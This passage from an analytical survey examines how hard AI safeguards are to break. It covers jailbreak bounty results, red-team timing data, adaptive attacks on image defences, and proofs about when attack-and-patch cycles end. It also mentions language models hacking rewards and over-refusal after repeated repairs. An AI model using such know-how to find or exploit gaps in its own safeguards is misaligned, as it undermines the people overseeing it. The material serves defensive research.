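The second interval covers nearly all of the first, but overlap doesn't prove that the rates are equal. If they were equal, the exchange classifier, which received a quarter of the queries, would have two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about 25% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with either an improvement or no improvement.

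Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. A difference at least this large in the newer systems' favour would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time, which is modest evidence that the rebuilds helped. That estimate assumes the discoveries were independent, but one skilled attacker may find several related weaknesses. Anthropic also changed the reward scheme and the questions before testing the two-stage system. The original system guarded a different model from the others, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

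The zeros in the table depend on how "universal" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues generally define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Each of the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so arguably all of them qualify, including the one in the final system. The study reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for that system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the term there means a jailbreak that yielded detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

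A count of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on who was searching. Participants in the reward programme sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system went through the same kind of programme, so its participants could also have missed universal jailbreaks.

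### How long an expert needs

Another way to track progress is to measure how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. With the developers' cooperation, the institute's testers looked for a way to make each system answer questions about biological misuse. The first took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because they had to develop a new one. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

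Progress was very uneven across kinds of harm. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team (its team of simulated attackers). In a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into biology, where an extra filter is most clearly justified, but such a filter may do nothing for other subjects. The institute also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so the improvement seems to come from work on safeguards, and more capable models can't be expected to bring it on their own.

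The newest figures are from 2026 and concern hacking. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The security vendor Penligent has summarised the system card, OpenAI's official report on its tests, for the later GPT-5.6 models. According to that summary, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and didn't appear to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

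OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which would take a single chip about 80 years. Some of that work may have come after the institute's tests, so the two results don't directly conflict. But if Penligent's summary is right, a small team could still find openings in hours while OpenAI was investing heavily in finding them first.

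### Does a longer search mean that the cycle is slowing?

The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is too large to dismiss, even though it comes from only two systems. It probably understates the defenders' progress, because the institute's testers had presumably gained experience and better tools in the meantime. Copying a jailbreak from the internet is no longer likely to be enough to get help with biological weapons from one of the best-defended models.

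It is less clear that search times are still rising. The later figures of six hours and "within hours" are no higher than the seven hours from 2025. But they are for hacking, where legitimate and harmful requests can look very similar, and they may be based on different standards of success. The figures are consistent with either a steady rise in biology, with hacking some way behind, or a single large jump when developers first added serious filters. To distinguish between these explanations, the same team would have to test successive models with the same questions.

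Discovery times can also mislead because they usually cover only the attackers who succeeded. The one high-risk vulnerability found in Anthropic's final system took its discoverer 30 hours, but the programme as a whole took 1,736 hours. The larger number is a better estimate of the effort needed per discovery, but it is very imprecise because it is based on a single discovery. The true average could plausibly be anything from about 300 hours to tens of thousands.

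Many attackers can also search at once. If it takes about 1,736 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability and 1,000 people each try for an hour a day, one of them will find one roughly every two days. An attack now takes each person much longer, but on a service with millions of users, the cycle of attacks and patches could still repeat quickly. Developers can ban accounts that keep trying, a risk that participants in a reward programme don't face. They can also patch soon after a discovery, a practice called rapid response, to shorten the time a jailbreak stays useful.

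Expert hours also become a worse measure of the effort an attack takes as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, another attack may mainly require computing time and queries.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on people and machines to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. The cycle of attacks and patches may therefore have slowed considerably for some developers and hardly at all for others, though an attacker who can use any of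 the four models only has to jailbreak the weakest.

Developers' own scores have improved as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large, but OpenAI chose the tests itself, and they cover only the model's own refusals, before any filters. OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they still fail. It started a new round of attacks on Astra before the model's release, and only that round can show how much harder the next jailbreak will be to find.

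Delaying attackers can be valuable even if they always get through in the end. The UK AI Security Institute points out that any given level of capability becomes cheaper to build over time, so models with weaker safeguards, or none, will eventually match today's best models. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and others time to prepare before then. A defence has to hold until those preparations are in place, and how long it holds depends only partly on how many hours an expert needs to beat it.

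## Why the full distribution of adversarial inputs is hard to model

Red teams and reward programmes find attacks one at a time, and each repair covers roughly what they found. Developers would do better if they could prepare for all the attacks a model will ever face, including those nobody has thought of yet. If attacks followed a distribution, as photographs do, developers could estimate it and train on it. They have tried four main strategies:

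- treat the attacks collected so far as a sample, and estimate from it how often the model will fail
- train a generator, a model that proposes new attacks, and train the defence on what it produces
- specify a perturbation set, or learn one from examples, and train on the worst inputs in it
- model the legitimate inputs instead, and reject whatever looks unlikely

All four have had some success, but each has trouble with an attacker who reacts to the defence.

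### How a defence changes the attacks it faces

Attackers choose their inputs with a particular defence in mind, as spammers did. Let P(d) be the distribution of attacks that people submit when they face defence d. The trouble then arises as follows:

1. Developers collect attacks on their current defence, d₀. These are a sample from P(d₀).
2. They build a new defence, d₁, that does well on the sample.
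3. Attackers try d₁, give up whatever no longer works and look for something that does.
4. The attacks now come from P(d₁), for which the old sample is a poor guide.

Collecting more attacks in step 1 improves the estimate of P(d₀), but it doesn't bring P(d₀) closer to P(d₁). Suppose attackers use 100 techniques, and a new filter stops the 99 most common ones, which made up 99.9% of past attacks. The filter fails on only 0.1% of past attacks, but it will fail on every new attack if all attackers switch to the remaining technique.

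*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measures such a shift for AI agents that read web shop pages. It tests two lightweight defences that transform what the agent sees, one by compressing it and the other by adding noise. With either defence, the agent was still right about 40% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the transformation. Against an attacker who did, accuracy with the same defences was 8.3% for compression and 12.1% for noise.

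However, attackers often skip step 3. Many people copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up if it fails. In the example with 100 techniques, if only 1% of attackers switch and the rest carry on as before, the filter fails about 1.1% of the time. A model fitted to past attacks is then a good defence, at least if a few successful attacks do little harm.

Other attackers would like to adapt but can't afford the computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a defence that cleans up images with a generative model. The attack cut accuracy to 14.1% in the worst case, but it took two data-centre GPUs two days, or about 16 images per GPU per day. An attacker may well pay for that to get a single picture past the defence, but probably not to get thousands past it.

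### What a million passed tests prove

Suppose developers draw n inputs independently from some distribution, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n independent tests drawn at random from a distribution of inputs, without a single failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability on that distribution is below about 3/n. After a million passed tests, the bound is about 3 in a million. It holds for any model and requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it covers only inputs from the distribution that the tests came from. Even on those inputs, a service with 10 million messages a day could average up to 30 failures a day.

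The bound is of little use against an attacker who searches for failures. Suppose one in a billion inputs from the test distribution makes the model fail. A million tests will miss all of these inputs 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who finds one can make the model fail every time by resubmitting it. Redwood Research's injury classifier had a similar gap. It removed nearly all injuries from continuations of ordinary stories, but contractors soon found some that it missed.

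The bound extends to attackers whose choices are limited. If an attacker can make no input more than K times as common as it was in the tests, the failure probability is at most K times as large, or about 3K/n. With K = 1,000 and a million tests, that is 0.3%, which may be acceptable. But an attacker who always sends the same one-in-a-billion input makes it a billion times as common, and the bound becomes 3,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

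### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A sample of failed attacks contains more information than a count of zero successes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict model failures that haven't happened yet. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a forbidden answer to it. If a model complies with a query once in 1,000 tries, a test that asks only once will probably miss this.

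The most dangerous query in a large batch tends to be worse than the most dangerous one in a small batch, and Jones and colleagues found that it gets worse at a predictable rate. If p(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries, then roughly

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants, which they estimate from the ten highest values in the test sample. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of success, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed 1 time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will succeed 1 time in 10.

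Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

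Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment that counted any answer with a telltale keyword also gave accurate forecasts.

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts are therefore most useful for estimating failures when very many people use a model in ordinary ways, since small risks add up at that scale. Jones and colleagues also note that searching for failures, instead of sampling them, can find ones too rare to matter in practice. That is a fair point about accidental failures, but an attacker can use the same search to find rare failures and trigger them deliberately.

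### Testing on attacks left out of training

Researchers can't test a defence on attacks that nobody has invented, but they can leave some known attacks out of its training and test it on those. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, did this with photographs from 100 classes. Their six test attacks included artificial fog, snow and stretching, each tuned to do as much harm as possible. A network scores 100 if it resists an attack as well as a network trained on that attack. An undefended network averaged 14 across the six attacks.

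Adversarial training helped, but training against stronger attacks made the network less robust to other types. When the training attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255, the network scored 72.1 against attacks of the same type and 42.3 against the six other types. Raising the limit to 16 levels increased the first score to 89.1 but lowered the second to 37.5. Developers who tested only with the attack type used in training would have chosen the second network, even though it did worse against the other six.

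Training on attacks that limit the total change to a picture, instead of the change to each pixel, gave a better score of 50.7 on the six attacks. Training on both types took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9, so adding known attacks to the training did very little for the unknown ones in this case.

In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) used the full 1,000-class ImageNet collection and eight test attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation.

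| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Average accuracy under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks with a limit per pixel | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks with a limit on the total change | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% |

Accuracy varied widely between attacks. The network that averaged 13.9% got 39.7% right under an attack based on JPEG compression but only 0.3% under the coloured polygons, so an attacker who can choose will use polygons.

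Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, make the same distinction formally. Let K now stand for the set of attacks that may occur, and let err(h, A) be the error of classifier h under attack A. Then we have

average error = E[err(h, A)], with A drawn according to how often attackers use it

worst-case error = max err(h, A), over all A in K

Developers who know how often attackers use each attack can aim for a low average error. If attackers choose their attack after seeing the defence, the worst-case error matters more. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The classifiers did fairly well on average, but each did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. According to a later paper, *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the best method kept only 3.3% accuracy. Accuracy was this low partly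 because the benchmark includes very strong attacks, so the result depends on how much an attacker can distort the input.

### Training on a generator's attacks

A generator could in principle supply the attacks missing from the list. Kaufmann and colleagues tested one such method, the Meta Noise Generator, in which a second network learns which changes to the training pictures best prepare the classifier for several types of attack. These attacks all limit how much the pixels can change. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy under unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 from 21.4% to 51.1%.

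The true gain is probably much smaller. In the same paper, networks of the same design with ordinary adversarial training score 41.5% and 45.8% on this benchmark. Generating ordinary pictures also seems to help about as much as generating attacks. Ordinary adversarial training reached 51.5% with a thousand times as many training pictures, all artificial, although it also used weaker attacks.

A generator can produce only the kinds of input that its design and training allow. If developers reward it for beating the current defence, it becomes an automated attacker and the process resembles min-max training. Within those limits, it can then adapt as the defence changes, which a fixed sample can't. A generator that imitates past attacks is still fitted to P(d₀), even if it produces millions of new examples.

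### Specifying or learning the perturbation set

A perturbation set specifies which inputs are possible but not how likely they are. Min-max training minimizes the model's loss on the worst input in the set, so the defender doesn't need to know which inputs the attacker prefers. Choosing the set is difficult, however. A limit on the change to each pixel is easy to define, but it excludes many changes that people would hardly notice, such as shifting the whole picture slightly to one side.

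Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change that people can't see. Since nobody has a formula for human perception, they measured the distance between two pictures by comparing the activity inside a neural network:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

where φ(x) lists the activity in the network's layers for picture x, suitably scaled. They checked this against human judgement by showing people a picture and an altered copy for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. The distance predicted very well how often people noticed the change, with a correlation of 0.94 across the different attacks.

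They then ran min-max training on all pictures within a certain distance and tested the network on five other types of attack. The "all five" result in the table counts only pictures that the network classified correctly under all of these attacks.

| Training on photographs from 100 classes | No attack | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks with a limit per pixel | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
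| Attacks with a limit on the total change | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual attacks | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The new network was more than twice as good as the next best on the five attacks, although it hadn't trained on any of them. This is good evidence that a better perturbation set can protect against unfamiliar attacks. But when Laidlaw and colleagues searched the perceptual set itself with their strongest attack, the network got only 2.4% right. It had trained on a faster, weaker version of that attack. So the set was a good choice, but the network had learned to handle only part of it. The set also left out visible attacks that don't change what the picture shows, such as a sticker over one corner.

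Another approach is to learn the set from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collected pairs of pictures in which one was an altered version of the other, with changes such as fog, blur or pixelation. They trained a generator g that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce while z stays small:

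S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Changing z gradually can turn fog into blur and blur into pixelation, so the set also includes mixtures that weren't in the data. Wong and Kolter proved that a well-trained generator of this type closely reproduces the changes in its training pairs. They trained one such generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with twelve kinds of corruption and used it to train classifiers.

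| What the classifier trained on | Ordinary pictures | Three new kinds of corruption | Worst case in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 95.2% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| The twelve corruptions | 90.6% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Training on the learned set was better than training on the corruptions themselves by every measure, and it hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. Searching for the worst cases made a large difference when an attacker could choose the input, but almost none for the new corruptions, where random samples did about as well.

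The worst-case figures come from a search of the same learned set that the classifier trained on, so they don't show how it would do against an attacker who makes changes that the generator can't produce. The pairs also came from ordinary corruptions, not attacks. Learning from such pairs suits defenders who expect bad weather or poor lighting. In Wong and Kolter's test on a network that identifies the materials in a scene, training on the worst lighting in a learned set raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4%. But no collection of pairs can include changes that attackers haven't invented yet.

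### Why legitimate inputs can look less likely than foreign ones

Developers can model legitimate inputs with a density model, which gives each input x a likelihood p(x). The likelihood should be high for inputs like the training data and low for everything else, so developers could reject any input below a threshold.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can fail badly even without an attacker. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where lower means more likely. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. Under the model, a typical house number is therefore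 about 10^994 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

The same happened with two other types of density model and with other pairs of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothes assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes. The effect isn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

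A simple example shows how this is possible. Imagine pictures in which each pixel's value independently follows a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The single most likely picture is plain grey, because every pixel has its most likely value. But with 3,072 values per picture, practically every picture drawn from this distribution looks like noise rather than plain grey. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result similarly, using the averages and variances of the two datasets. A picture that varies less than the training data can have a very high likelihood even though it looks nothing like that data.

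A minimum likelihood threshold would therefore reject many legitimate pictures before it rejected the house numbers. Also rejecting pictures with unusually high likelihood would catch the house numbers. But an attacker who can see the score can adjust an input until its likelihood is about average, just as attackers adjust inputs to get past other rejectors.

Density models can also do the classifying. A generative classifier learns a separate likelihood p(x|y) for each label y and combines them using Bayes' rule:

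p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / [sum of p(x|y′) p(y′) over all labels y′]

A classifier that compares the likelihood of the same picture under different labels avoids part of the problem with house numbers, because whatever makes the picture likely under every label cancels out. Researchers have built such classifiers from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. But an attacker can still look for a small change that makes a picture of a cat more likely under "dog" than under "cat". The classifier also takes a lot of computation to run, since it has to evaluate the picture under every label. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive networks on the RobustBench leaderboard still rely on adversarial training. The paper uses diffusion models to improve that training, which adds no computation when the classifier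 runs.

### Cleaning inputs instead of rejecting them

Diffusion models can also clean up a picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove both the noise and the changes. Ideally, this produces a legitimate picture with the same content. The diffusion model needs only legitimate pictures for training, so developers don't have to predict attacks.

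According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original version, DiffPure, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The best defences of other kinds reached about 65% for the same type of network. *DiffAttack* (2023) then introduced an attack designed for purifiers, which cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%.

The first tests were too weak partly because purification is hard to attack properly. It involves many steps and gives a different result each time, so the gradients that attackers follow are noisy and take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the use of attacks designed for adversarially trained networks. *ADBM* (2024) also found the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and ran a longer attack that averages over many random runs and computes the gradient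 through the whole process.

Attackers often take the shortcut of computing gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this works against blurring and compression but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean pictures. Purification is meant to give the classifier a clean input, but it rarely restores the original picture and mostly smooths the attacker's changes into something more regular.

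A later attack, DiffBreak, makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural variation, so a diffusion model is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, while the paper's own new purifier kept 90.1%. DiffPure's results were also impressive before researchers designed attacks for it, so the new purifier will need similar testing by people trying to break it.

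### Judging inputs by their meaning

The strongest reply to the argument about moving distributions is that a defence only needs to make the right decision on each input, which it can do without an estimate of how likely each attack is. If a filter is right about every input an attacker can submit, its error is zero under P(d₀), P(d₁) and every other distribution, so attackers gain nothing by changing tactics. The Rejectron guarantee uses a similar idea, since it holds for any inputs the attacker picks as long as the correct labels stay the same.

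There are usually far fewer forbidden subjects than ways to disguise them, which suggests training filters on what is forbidden instead of on how people have asked for it. Anthropic does this when it generates training examples from written rules. With 200 subjects and 1,000 disguises, a complete list of attacks has 200,000 entries, or 200 million if attackers apply two disguises in turn, but a filter still has only 200 subjects to recognise. A filter that checks answers has a further advantage, because attackers who want a usable recipe can only disguise it in ways they can reverse.

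The experiments on images partly support this reply. Laidlaw and colleagues got better protection against unfamiliar attacks by using a distance measure closer to what people see. Networks that learn more about pictures in general also tend to do better, even without training on attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two versions of the same network family, each with 198 million parameters. The newer version first learned from unlabeled pictures and had a slightly different design. It kept 19.1% accuracy under unforeseen attacks, compared with 10.6% for the older one.

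Developers can't give a model the meaning of "forbidden" directly. They train it on examples, and it learns a rule that agrees with the intended one on those examples and on many others. An attacker can then search for inputs on which the two rules differ. Human Go players understand a ring of stones as a single idea, but the Go program KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after long training on others. Whether an input is forbidden can also depend on context that a filter doesn't have. For instance, someone might ask for a dangerous procedure in ten harmless-looking pieces over several days.

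So the reply is right that developers don't have to predict what attackers will do, though they still have to make the learned rule match the intended one on every input an attacker can reach. That is also very hard, as the 2.4% accuracy under the perceptual attack illustrates. But the intended rule doesn't change in response to the defence, as the distribution of attacks does. A correct decision on an input remains correct when attackers change tactics, so repairs can add up if later training doesn't undo them.

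## Under what conditions finding and repairing attacks comes to an end

If every repair lasts, each one leaves fewer attacks open, so the cycle of attacks and patches might eventually run out of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that it does under certain assumptions. An attack in their model can be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the tools the model can use. Let X be the set of all possible attacks and D_t the set of attacks that the defence stops in round t. The unresolved set is then everything in X that is not in D_t. The assumptions are:

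- Persistent discovery: in every round, testers find each unresolved attack with probability at least q, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- Effective repair: by the next round, the defence stops every attack that the testers found.
- Retention: the defence never stops working against an attack it has already closed.

The proof follows a single attack. If it is unresolved at the start of a round, testers find it with probability at least q, and the developers then repair it. It therefore survives the round with probability at most 1 − q. Retention means that it can't come back, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − q)^t. If there are N attacks, the chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

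P(some attack is unresolved after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − q)^t

The right-hand side approaches zero as t grows, so the developers eventually close every attack with probability 1. After ln(N/δ)/q rounds, the chance that any attack remains is below δ.

The result looks better than it is because the number of attacks appears only inside a logarithm. If testers find one attack per round, the chances of finding each of N open attacks can't add up to more than 1, so q is at most 1/N. With 10,000 attacks, q = 1/N and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 122,000 rounds.

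### Ten thousand attacks

Suppose testers pick one of 10,000 attacks at random in each round, and developers repair only that attack. When k attacks are still open, the testers pick an open one with probability k/N, so they need N/k rounds on average to find one. Adding up these waits gives the average time to close everything:

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 97,900 rounds

Finding and repairing every attack takes almost ten times as many rounds as there are attacks, because testers increasingly pick attacks that developers have already repaired. The last ten attacks alone take about 29,300 rounds.

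Repairs go much faster if each one closes a whole patch region. With 100 regions of 100 attacks each, the same sum with N = 100 gives about 519 rounds. The table shows how many attacks are still open as repairs proceed, and how many tries an attacker who also picks at random would need on average to find one.

| What each repair closes | Rounds so far | Attacks still open | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
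| One attack | 10,000 | about 3,680 | about 3 |
| One attack | 50,000 | about 67 | about 150 |
| A region of 100 | 100 | about 3,660 | about 3 |
| A region of 100 | 300 | about 490 | about 20 |

After 10,000 rounds of one repair each, the developers have closed nearly two thirds of the attacks, but the attacker still needs only about three tries. Most of the increase in the number of tries comes late in the process. An attacker who can tell which attacks are already closed would skip them and might need only one try.

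Some regions may be harder to find than others. If testers find a region once in 10,000 rounds on average, closing it takes about 10,000 rounds, however many attacks it contains. What counts as one region also depends on how the model generalises from a repair, which may not match how people group attacks. In Go, people see the ring attacks as one family, but KataGo seems to have needed many separate patches for them.

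### Attack surfaces that grow

New features make new attacks possible. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, became practical when context windows grew long enough to hold hundreds of invented exchanges. Majumdar and Chavan therefore extend their proof to an attack surface that keeps growing but is finite at any given time. If testers have some fixed chance of finding each attack once it becomes possible, and the other two assumptions hold, developers will eventually block each attack permanently, but there may never be a time when all of them are blocked.

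Suppose each round of extending a model's context window makes two new attacks possible, and developers repair one attack per round, oldest first. Attack number 1,000 becomes possible in round 500 and is repaired in round 1,000. Every other attack is also repaired eventually, but the backlog grows by one each round, so 1,000 attacks are still open after 1,000 rounds. If developers stop extending the context window, no new attacks become possible and they can finish the repairs.

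Testing can become less intensive over time, but not too quickly. If testers have a 1/(t + 1) chance of finding a particular attack in round t, the probability that they miss it in all of the first n rounds is 1/(n + 1), so they will almost certainly find it eventually. If the chance falls faster, as 1/(t + 1)², there is a 50% chance that they never find it. The general condition for almost certainly finding an attack is that the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity.

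### How well real models fit the assumptions

Ordinary software comes closer to the finite case. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, one release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all". A program contains a limited amount of code, and correcting a faulty line often blocks every input that exploited it. New code can still introduce flaws, so the attack surface may grow here too.

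The number of prompts that fit in a language model's context window is also finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of just 100 tokens. That is too many for developers to repair attacks one by one. They can finish only if their repairs block very large regions of possible prompts, and nobody knows how many such regions there are.

Persistent discovery is the hardest assumption to check, because testers can't easily tell how likely they were to find an attack they missed. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, suggests estimating the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of behaviour that no earlier test has shown. The chance of revealing a new vulnerability can't be higher than this. In the example with 10,000 attacks and single repairs, the chance of finding something new is 37% after 10,000 rounds and 0.7% after 50,000. A low estimate means that there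 is little left to find with this way of testing, but an attacker who searches differently may still find a lot.

Some flaws also take much longer to find than others. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate at which people discover vulnerabilities in new software falls as a power law, so slowly that some are found only after a very long time. In the bound N(1 − q)^t, q is the chance of finding the hardest attack, so a few obscure attacks can determine how long the whole process takes. *UltraFuzz* (2020) cites an empirical rule that the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs to be found in the same time, though the paper's own experiments with better-coordinated machines may contradict this rule.

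Combining several testing methods helps, because only one of them has to keep searching for any given attack. Automated tests may find attacks that people miss, and vice versa. Reports of real incidents also count as discovery, but they arrive only after an attack has done damage.

Evidence on effective repair is mixed:

- *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repairs rubrics, the lists of criteria used to grade a model's answers. After the first repair, the adversary found a new way to exploit the rubric in 247 of 293 cases, which a second round then patched.
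- *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that repairs software vulnerabilities and then attacks its own patches. An attack got past the current patch in 68 of 163 rounds, or 42%.
- *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates a society that keeps adding rules to close loopholes exploited by a language model in training. Many rules targeted the wording of an exploit and left its mechanism intact, and new loopholes kept appearing throughout 100 iterations.
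- *ARES* (2026) reports a much more successful repair of a language model and the reward model used to train it. The rate at which red-teaming found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%.

The process can finish even if some repairs fail. Majumdar and Chavan show that if a repair closes a region with probability s, the chance of closing that region in each round is at least s times the chance of finding it. With s = 58%, the 519 rounds in the earlier example would become about 894. This holds only if failed repairs don't damage earlier ones and s is above zero for every region. Patches that block only the wording of an exploit may never close its region.

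*ARES* also shows how the last few repairs can make a model less useful. Many of the failures that remained in its second round of testing involved ambiguous requests, where people may disagree about what is harmful. Training the model to refuse them all tends to make it refuse too many harmless requests. The proof for finite surfaces does not limit such refusals, so a model that refused everything would stop every attack in one round. Majumdar and Chavan suggest checking each update against a growing collection of past attacks and a collection of harmless prompts. This would catch some failures of retention, which also happen in practice, but it covers only the attacks in the collection.

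### Does incompleteness rule out a complete defence?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no set of guardrails can stop every attack. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules (of a suitable kind) leaves some true statements unproved. It goes as follows:

1. Take a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof.
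2. Pick a number n, and for each forbidden prompt x consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. The program then outputs x.
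4. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If n is large, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt x, the statement about x would be false, although the checker had accepted a proof of it.
5. So the checker never accepts a proof of any of these statements, even though infinitely many are true.

Vassilev's argument doesn't show that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statements that the checker can't prove are about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length. For example, if a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions and then adds a million random letters, a filter can refuse it after reading the first line, even though there may be no way to prove that every program that outputs the prompt is long.

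A guard that refuses everything is a simple counterexample, since no attack gets past it. Such a guard would be useless, but the theorem doesn't exclude it because it doesn't require the guard to accept harmless prompts. Step 3 also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts up to any given length, and a filter could use the same procedure to recognise them.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for context windows of limited size. If n is large enough in this version, a short program exists for every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for all of them. The theorem then holds only because the checker correctly rejects false statements.

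Vassilev recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails. Majumdar and Chavan accept the theorem but reply that it applies to a fixed defence. Each defence in a sequence can miss some attack even though every attack is eventually covered. That is correct, but the theorem doesn't establish the limit even for fixed defences.
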